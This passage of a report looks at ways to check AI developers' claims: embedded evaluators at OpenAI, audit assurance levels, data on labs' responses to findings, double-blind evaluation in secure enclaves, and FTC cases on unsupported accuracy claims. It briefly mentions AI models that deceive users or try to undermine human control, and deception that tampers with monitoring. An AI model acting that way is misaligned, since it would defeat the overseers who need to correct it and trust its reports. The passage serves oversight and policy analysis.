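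- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Transluce's task is the closest of these to checking a lab's own figures. A system card may report that a new model deceives users less often than the old one, and Transluce should be able to tell whether the test behind that figure measures deception. Apollo's right to describe its limits also matters a good deal, because if OpenAI refuses an evaluator access to half the relevant records and the evaluator then finds no problem, readers need to know about the refusal.

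The pilot is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his offer of "employee level" access with a programme that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks it falls short but welcomes it, since OpenAI acted voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published before the pilot began, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit can be a sensible trial, but OpenAI may train a new model a month after the evaluators leave, and they would not have assessed it.

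### Access and evidence

Brookings titled a September article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Evaluators can have desks, passes and thousands of internal documents and still produce nothing that helps the public judge a claim. To produce evidence, they have to use their access to test something specific and then report their methods and findings.

Reviewers inside a company can verify a claim only if it is specific enough to be wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying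 developers' safety claims, which would require developers to start making claims that can be tested this way.

By this standard the "40%" claim is unusually good. It specifies a number, a baseline and a type of data, so if it were false, a reviewer with the logs could find out within a day. A statement such as "our safeguards are robust" contains nothing a reviewer could measure. Labs publish both kinds of claim, and a reviewer's general approval of the company can make the vague ones look as if someone had checked them.

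A reviewer might also be good at one part of the job and not at another. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates producing facts from analysing the evidence a company already has, and suggests that the two need very different skills. Rerunning 500 prompts is routine engineering, but deciding whether the old system was a fair baseline takes someone who knows how such systems are tuned and what else the company could have compared.

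### Whether companies act on the findings

A review can also be useful by getting the company to fix what it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public signs of that. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models and narrowed them down:

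1. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a safety hazard under the labs' own published policies.
2. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
3. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company had to have documented it publicly and credited the finding.

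They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as unanswered, because the study counts a lab as not responding if it fixed a fault privately or without saying who had found it. If labs had privately fixed half of these 154 faults, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Labs do make some private fixes. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems that developers corrected before release. The 14% figure also covers only published reports, so it doesn't show how labs respond to confidential advice from an on-site reviewer, which is easier and less embarrassing to respond to.

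The result does establish that outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding led to anything. Casper, who also co-authored the paper on access levels and the auditing proposal, has argued for stronger outside review, but the coding rules are explicit enough for a sceptic to reapply them. A lab could improve its score with little effort by publishing a list of findings with its response to each, including its reasons for rejecting any.

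### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of audits for frontier labs. They define *frontier AI auditing* as a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously checking whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether the way it builds and runs its systems meets the relevant standards. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that might carry them out, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the idea as well as experience of the work.

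They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas Charnock's levels describe what a company provides to the reviewer. The cost estimates below are Brundage and colleagues' own and are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
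| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of test logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models and the authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
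| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

According to Brundage and colleagues, the best practice at the start of 2026 reached AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with a lot of investment. Apollo's four-month pilot inside OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in length and setting. Whether it reaches that level will depend on what OpenAI shows Apollo, and on whether Apollo bases its conclusions on records it has checked or on what staff tell it.

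Brundage and colleagues stress that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. An auditor might approve the main product while a riskier model runs internally. Or, after the audit, the company might change a filter, add a tool or send some requests to a different model, so customers no longer use the system the auditor tested. They therefore want a certificate to lapse when something important changes.

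### An audit of the "40%" claim

Their proposal is about safety and security, so an audit would cover the claim only if the errors could do harm, as wrong medical answers could. But the levels are still useful for deciding how much checking the claim needs.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, the company gives an auditor access to both models for a few weeks. The auditor runs its own prompts through each to see whether the new model makes fewer errors. Customers can't make this comparison once the old model is gone. But the auditor still relies on the company for everything about the internal traffic, including how it chose the 500 prompts, who graded the answers and whether it tried other versions. A fair conclusion would be "the new model made fewer errors on our prompts, and we saw nothing to contradict the company's figure".

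An AAL-2 auditor would also see test logs and decision records, and could rerun some of the company's tests. It could compare the two systems prompt by prompt, which in the earlier example determined whether the gain could be due to chance. It could look for the other 26 candidates and for earlier definitions of "error". It could also ask engineers to spend as much effort tuning the old model as they had on the new one, then measure both again on fresh prompts. This would be the most valuable test, because it would separate real progress from neglect of the baseline.

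Auditors at this level work from samples, and a fairly small sample can go a long way. Suppose the company had wrongly marked ten of the new model's bad answers as correct. The model would then have made 25 errors, not 15, and there would be no improvement at all. The ten bad answers are among 485 that the company marked as correct. If the auditor regrades $n$ of these at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is

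$$1 - \binom{475}{n} \Big/ \binom{485}{n},$$

which is about 47% for 30 answers and 90% for 100. One wrong grade could be an honest mistake, but it would give the auditor a reason to regrade the rest.

Sampling doesn't help with records the auditor never learns about. If the company kept the results of the 26 losing candidates on a separate system and didn't mention them, an AAL-2 auditor might not notice. An AAL-3 auditor would have a better chance, because it would have been watching while the company built and tested the candidates. AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues partly modelled on the checking of arms control treaties, would be far more than a claim about product quality needs.

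Checking a single comparison would take a small part of the work of an AAL-2 audit, since much of the cost comes from examining a whole company. Even a full audit at that level looks expensive for one sentence in an announcement, but a lab that already has an auditor on site for safety reasons could ask it to check a few headline figures too. However, no level of audit can show that the improvement will carry over to a Portuguese-speaking hospital.

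### Who picks and pays the auditor

AI companies currently choose most of their own evaluators, and the funding for evaluations comes from philanthropy and the companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, one that financial auditing shares. They cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

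Paying evaluators a fixed fee regardless of the result isn't a sufficient safeguard, because an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model. Even a non-profit that takes no payment from labs faces this pressure, since it can't do its work without their cooperation. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a critic who writes about work at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be. It also objects that evaluations shift the burden of proof, so that outsiders have to show a model is dangerous when the company should have to show it is safe.

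The field is so small that ordinary rules of independence are hard to apply. In other professions, an auditor starts to look dependent when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. To stay within the 10% limit, an auditor would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier labs willing to pay. Many of the people with the right skills used to work for a lab and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit but let them help if they disclose it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned of dangers from AI.

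Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay for audits, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or large customers. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. At AAL-3 and above, they would require somebody other than the audited company to pay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for relying on liability and insurance instead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes making AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if nobody can prove negligence, and requiring them to carry insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a stronger reason to examine the company closely than an auditor the company pays. Since no insurer could cover the worst disasters, Weil would also let courts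 award extra damages in smaller cases that came close to one.

Supporters of auditing reply that insurers need audits too. Insurers have little data on AI risks, so some exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers comparable information they could use to set prices. Weil is one of the co-authors, although the paper says that not every author endorses every claim. Auditing and insurance fit together fairly well, especially if the insurer hires the auditor. However, neither liability nor insurance would do much about an exaggerated claim of a 40% improvement, because a customer who gets 10% instead has rarely suffered a harm that a court would compensate.

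A reviewer inside a company also depends on its staff being willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

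Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is private. Companies need rules on confidential information, and a well-meaning employee could break them while helping an evaluator. But the three also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, evaluators will hear less from the people most likely to know about a neglected baseline or an omitted test result. OpenAI's terms for its four embedded evaluators include a section on discussions with employees. An agreed list of topics that staff may discuss freely, with a named person to settle disputes, would protect both sides.

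### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. As of 5 December, neither deadline had passed.

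OpenAI has presented its pilot with the four evaluators as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is a little awkward because an auditor without agreed criteria can check whether a company's figures are accurate but has no shared standard for judging whether its controls are good enough. The commitment to hire an auditor also does not specify how much the auditor will see. A few weeks with a model and some documents would support much weaker conclusions than several months with test logs and free access to staff.

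## Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

An auditor inside a company sees its secrets and promises not to reveal them. Some engineers prefer to rely on hardware that lets two organisations run a test together without seeing each other's material. Google tried this on one of its commercial models in the summer of 2026.

### The evaluator's dilemma

An outsider who wants to test a proprietary model on secret questions has two obvious options. One is to send the questions through the company's ordinary interface, but this gives the company the questions, which lose much of their value if they reach its training data. The other is to ask for a copy of the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces, and run the test elsewhere. The company will almost always refuse, because the weights are its main asset. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind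 Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

As a compromise, the company usually promises by contract not to store the questions, but it could still do so by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites this worry as the reason OpenAI's o3 took the ARC-AGI test only on a "semi-private" set of problems and not on the fully hidden one.

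They call the dilemma a *mutual privacy problem* and define it with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information it needs from the evaluator. $P_E$ and $R_E$ are the same for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing,$$

so that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator's secrets can include its scoring rule as well as its questions, because a company that knows the rule can train a model to satisfy it.

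### How an enclave protects both sides

Trask and colleagues propose *double-blind evaluation*, in which the evaluator can't see the model and the company can't see the questions. The test runs in a *secure enclave*, a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The protection works as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
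2. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who opened the machine and read the memory would find only scrambled data.
3. As the software loads, each layer takes a *hash* of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one.
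4. The hardware signs the list of hashes. This is *attestation*, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running.
5. Developers publish the source code and build it in a way that always produces the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can repeat the build and see which software a hash stands for.
6. Before sending any data, each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also supplies a random number that must appear in the attestation, so nobody can reuse an old one.

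Encryption doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave copies it somewhere else. The operating system therefore has no remote login, and programs can't send messages freely.

An enclave protects a customer's data from the owner of the computer. It can also protect two customers' data from each other, but both must approve the program before it runs. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. They send their balances only after checking that the enclave is running that program.

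An AI evaluation is harder because the code may be secret too. The company doesn't want to reveal how it runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades. But neither side can safely approve a program it can't read, because the program might send that side's data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list can include adding two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection. Software checks the hidden parts against the list when a side submits its code. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send the questions out, even without knowing what it calculates.

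PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the submissions and approvals. Either side can first upload a fake version of its model or questions so that the other can write compatible code. The two sides decide in advance who will receive the result. One side has to rent the enclave, and that side can switch it off but gets no other special power.

### The Gemini pilot

The pilot ran two tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a year-old model that was the fastest and cheapest in Google's 2.5 family. In the first, AVERI, the institute that promotes AI audits, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered hazards such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts,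 designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The pilot ran entirely on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip, in a Google Cloud machine whose Intel processor encrypts its memory. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at under 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia's own 2023 tests and did not measure it in the pilot.

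*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much the protection slows newer chips by running the same models on the same machine with it on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their speed when answering prompts, while some standard set-ups lost 30 to 40%. Encryption barely affects the calculations, but it adds about 12 millionths of a second to each instruction the main processor sends to the graphics chip. In one simulation, one step of text generation needed 181 instructions and took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the instructions together reduced the delay to 4%. Both researchers work for a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

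The pilot produced no public score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, then gave Google a confidential report with a small amount of quantitative data. The public therefore learned that such a test is possible, but not how safe Gemini is. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, although it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

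Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps between the pilot and their design:

- Rewriting Gemini's code to use only operations from open libraries would have taken too much work. Some of Google's code therefore stayed in the enclave without AVERI being able to read or restrict it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.
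- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

At each of these points AVERI had to trust Google where the full design would have let it check for itself.

Even so, the pilot went well beyond an earlier trial, run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret ones, so nobody would have lost anything if the enclave had leaked. The researchers also did not try to hide the model's design.

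In the 2024 trial, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, most of it human effort, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

The pilot didn't attempt to run a model across many chips, as the largest models require. Using more chips also creates more ways for secrets to leak, since the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model. Even so, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March 2026 to research private evaluation methods with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for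 cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where the questions are themselves sensitive.

### Whom the two sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip makers, Intel and Nvidia in the pilot. An attacker could forge an attestation if the secret numbers in a chip leaked or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates. The manufacturer also supplies the lowest layers of software, which nobody else can inspect or rebuild. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable, partly because every customer gets the same version, so a cloud provider can't use it to target one victim.

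They argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. A cloud provider usually has little interest in a particular customer's data, but in the pilot Google also owned the model, so it had more reason than anyone to want the questions. There is no sign that it tried to see them, and spying on a government institute to improve a cheap, year-old model would have been a foolish risk. But a sceptic can fairly object that Google provided both the enclave and the services used to verify it.

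The 2024 trial avoided this overlap by using Microsoft's cloud and having Microsoft and Nvidia check the attestation. If Google did the same, it would have to send its encrypted weights to a competitor's data centre and would become the one relying on the enclave to keep them secret.

Mistakes in the design can matter as much as dishonesty. WhatsApp uses enclaves to let an AI model summarise messages that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, is not supposed to be able to read. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An evaluator with very dangerous questions should want a similar review before uploading them.

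The company has to trust the evaluator too. Google couldn't read the prompts or the answers, so it had no way to show that AVERI had graded an answer wrongly. If evaluators start publishing scores from such tests, companies will probably ask for a way to appeal, such as a third party who can decrypt a sample.

### Two alternatives to enclaves

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test on a dangerous subject without publishing the answers. Experts write questions and hash their answers. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers too. An auditor, without seeing the answers, keeps the questions for which enough hashes match and publishes them with the hashes. A developer can then put the questions to a model, hash its answers and check them against the published hashes.

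This works only for short answers with one exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical, because any difference in wording changes the hash. The answers also have to be hard to guess, because anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which matches. Bricman therefore suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes a processor core about a minute to compute. Trying 10,000 chemical names would then take one core about a week, but 100 cores less than two hours. A language model could shorten the search further by suggesting the most likely names first.

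Hashmarks also can't stop a company from misreporting its score. Bricman mentions *zero-knowledge proofs* as a possible solution. These let someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. A company would publish a hash of its weights and later a proof that the model with that hash had answered, say, 470 of 500 questions correctly. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

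The proof is hard to produce because it has to cover the whole calculation, and proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion operations for each word or part of a word it writes. If it gives 500 answers of 500 such pieces each, the proof has to cover about 4 quadrillion operations. In 2023 Bricman thought the tools were still at an early stage. At a workshop in May 2026, researchers were still discussing such proofs as a way to verify AI systems, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

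| Method | Does the company see the questions? | What outsiders have to trust | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's ordinary interface | Yes | The company's promise not to keep them | Questions may leak into training |
| Secure enclave | No | Chip makers, cloud provider and software | Legal agreements and code review |
| Hashmark | Yes, but not the answers | The company's report of its own score | Short, exact answers only |
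| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | The mathematics behind the proof | Very heavy computing |

The evaluator never receives the weights under any of these methods.

### A protocol for the "40%" claim

These tools could also help to check the hypothetical claim of "40% fewer errors". Here the company owns both models and the data, so only the company has secrets to protect. Outsiders want proof that the announced figure came from those models and that data, and attestation can provide much of that proof. The protocol below is original to this report, and Trask and colleagues neither propose nor test it.

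1. The company publishes a hash of the old model, a hash of the new one and a hash of the program that will grade the answers. Each model's hash covers its settings, standing instructions and filters as well as its weights.
2. The company then records a week of traffic and publishes a hash of the whole record. It adds a long random number to the record first, so that nobody can use the hash to test guesses about what users wrote.
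3. An outside auditor publishes another random number, which determines the 2,000 requests that the enclave will draw from the record, with no more than one from each user.
4. The company loads all the files into an enclave on another company's cloud. The auditor checks the attestation, and a program inside the enclave checks each file against its published hash.
5. Both models answer the same 2,000 requests, and the grading program marks the answers.
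6. The enclave releases only the difference in error rates and its 95% interval, in a signed statement that includes all the hashes. It then deletes everything else.

Much of the test's protection against a biased result comes from the order of its steps. The company fixes both models before the users write their requests, so it can't have trained either model on them. It also has to choose its new model without seeing these results. If it picked one of 27 candidates because that one scored highest on an earlier test, partly by luck, the luck won't carry over to this test. The random draw comes after the company has fixed the record, so the company can't pick the requests that suit the new model.

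Suppose that only the old model fails on $b = 60$ of the $n = 2{,}000$ requests, only the new one fails on $c = 20$, and both fail on 40. The old model has then made 100 errors (5%) and the new one 60 (3%). The difference and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.02, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.0044.$$

The 95% interval for the gain is about 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. As NIST explains for single scores, a simple interval like this is wider than necessary if the claim covers only these 2,000 requests.

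A company that publishes both the absolute and the relative reduction in its error rate also reveals the old and new rates. For example, a drop of 2 percentage points is a 40% reduction only if the old rate was about 5%. To hide the rates, the company could have the enclave release only the relative reduction, which in this example would be 40%, with an interval from about 25 to 52%.

The company also has to announce each run before it starts and publish every result. Otherwise it could repeat the test every week and publish only the best result. Limiting the number of runs also protects users. Bricman points out that someone who can change one answer and ask for the total again will learn whether that answer was right. Similarly, anyone who could rerun this test with one request left out would learn something about how the models handled that request.

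Grading is the weakest part of the protocol. Human graders have to read users' messages, which then leave the enclave. An AI grader avoids this, but its scores may be biased toward one system's style. A compromise would be to use an AI grader and let the auditor read 100 of the requests and answers under a confidentiality agreement, to see how often the grader was wrong about each model.

### What the protocol would leave open

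The result would show that two particular models differed by about 2 points on a random sample of a particular record. It would not show whether the old model was well tuned, because the hash fixes that model's settings but doesn't reveal whether better ones existed. The auditor could ask for an extra stage before the final test, in which the enclave tries 30 settings for each model on separate requests and keeps the best for each. This could remove much of a lead that came from neglect of the old model. But an automatic search can't replace months of engineering, so the old model might still be at a disadvantage.

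It also wouldn't show that the record is representative. The company supplies the record, and software in an enclave can't distinguish a real user's request from one an employee wrote. The company might also leave out a country or a product where the new model does badly. A reviewer with access to the company's server logs could look for such gaps.

Customers could avoid this problem by testing the models on their own data inside the enclave. A Portuguese hospital, for example, could load several hundred of its own requests and learn which model makes fewer errors on them, a comparison that customers usually can't make. The enclave would keep patients' details hidden from the company and both models hidden from the hospital.

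Finally, the tested models may not be the ones people use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company may have an incentive to submit one version for evaluation and sell another, since the safest version may not be the most profitable. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. For the new model, the company could also run the product itself in enclaves, so that customers' software could check the hash each time it connects. Asad and Grunseid measured 1 to 3% extra computing on well-configured systems, which might be acceptable. An option that takes less computing is to save some of the product's answers and later recompute them with the tested model, although small differences between machines can change a model's wording even when nobody has cheated.

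The old model's identity is harder to verify. A company could submit a weakened copy as the previous version, and customers could not test the real one once it had been replaced. To prevent this, the company could publish a hash of every model on the day it launches. This would take almost no effort and reveal nothing about how the model works. Customers would still need evidence that the hash belonged to the version they were using, which they would have to collect while that version was still running.

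## Legal duties to support a claim

On-site reviews and tests in secure hardware require the company's consent, but a regulator can demand test logs and internal records without it. In the United States, a regulator can do this even when the claim appears in an ordinary advertisement.

### The reasonable basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC explains in its 1984 policy statement that customers take such a claim to mean that the advertiser has evidence for it. An advertiser without that evidence breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true.

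The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement includes a phrase such as "tests prove", the company must have at least the evidence it advertised. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a law firm's guide, adds that health and safety claims generally need stronger support, while boasts too exaggerated for anyone to believe need none. A company can therefore avoid the duty by replacing a measurable claim, such as "40% fewer errors", with an obvious exaggeration, such as "the most brilliant AI in the universe".

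The company would need to have measured both systems before announcing the "40%" claim. Counts of 25 and 15 errors might not be enough, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The company also needs evidence for whatever customers would reasonably take the claim to mean. If customers would expect a similar drop in errors on their own requests, a test on internal traffic might not support the claim.

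A neglected baseline is harder to challenge under this rule, because customers who switch from the poorly tuned old system do get fewer errors. The poor tuning would matter legally only if readers reasonably took the claim to mean that the new method is better. The FTC also doesn't ask for extra proof when an advertisement makes a comparison. In its *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising*, it objects to industry codes that hold comparisons with other brands to a higher standard than other claims.

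The FTC may consider evidence that a company gathers after making a claim, for example when deciding whether a case is worth bringing. But a later test can't substitute for evidence the company should have had when it made the claim.

The FTC once sent public demands for proof to many firms in an industry at the same time. It found these expensive and not very useful, so it decided to rely on private requests to individual companies. It also said it would rarely announce such an investigation before finishing it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the FTC has found a claim sound or never checked it.

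### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as more than 98% accurate on text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, while Workado's users mostly wanted to check marketing content. The FTC also alleged that the company had told customers it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

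In testing, the tool correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text written by AI. Customers who expected two mistakes in 100 would have got about 47, slightly fewer than with random guessing.

The FTC's analysis describes the test material behind the 53% figure as AI-generated, while its press release calls it "general-purpose content". If the test included only AI-written texts, the figure shows what share of them the tool identified, but not how often it mislabelled human writing as AI, and a tool that labelled every text as AI would score 100%.

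Anyone with access to the tool could have run a test like this one, but checking whether Workado had evidence for the 98% figure when it made the claim would have required the company's records. The FTC alleged that Workado had no competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The settlement is a *consent order*, a binding agreement between the company and the agency. Under it, Workado must:

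- have evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" before it makes a claim about how well such a product works;
- keep that evidence;
- post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making the claim;
- email eligible customers about the settlement;
- create certain records for ten years and keep them for five.

The order contains no fine and generally lasts 20 years. The FTC approved it on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

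Only Workado has to post a description of its evidence within a day. If every AI company had this duty, readers could check many of the claims in earlier sections much more easily, though a description could still leave out how many versions the company tried. Lawyers don't yet know exactly what the FTC will accept as reliable evidence of AI performance. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that companies will probably need information about both testing and training.

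### IntelliVision's facial recognition

IntelliVision's case involved several claims about its facial recognition software.

| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | The company had no evidence for this |
| Zero gender or racial bias | The company had no evidence for this |
| Training on millions of faces | The training images showed about 100,000 people |
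| A photo or video cannot fool the system | The company's support was inadequate |

Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports the figure of 100,000 people and also reports that test results from NIST undermined IntelliVision's claims. The FTC could compare a claim about the whole market with NIST's independent results. If the company had claimed to beat only its own previous software, the FTC would probably have had to rely on the company's records.

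Under the FTC's order, IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It may not claim the software is free of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). The order became final in mid-January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

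### The 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has applied the rule under both the Biden administration, in whose last days it finished the IntelliVision case, and the Trump administration, when it brought the Workado case. The larger change came in 2026, when the FTC turned its attention to frontier labs.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands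 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). As of early December, there were no reports of charges against either company.

Investigators could use the marketing materials and the internal records on safeguards to compare what a lab told customers with what its staff knew. It isn't publicly known whether they will also examine performance figures.

The investigation has also raised questions of fairness. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, also co-chairs the president's task force on AI, so the labs might suspect political motives even if the agency has good reasons for its demands. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the probe also covers an outside evaluator. Some evaluators might become more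 cautious about what they write down if a regulator can demand their files.

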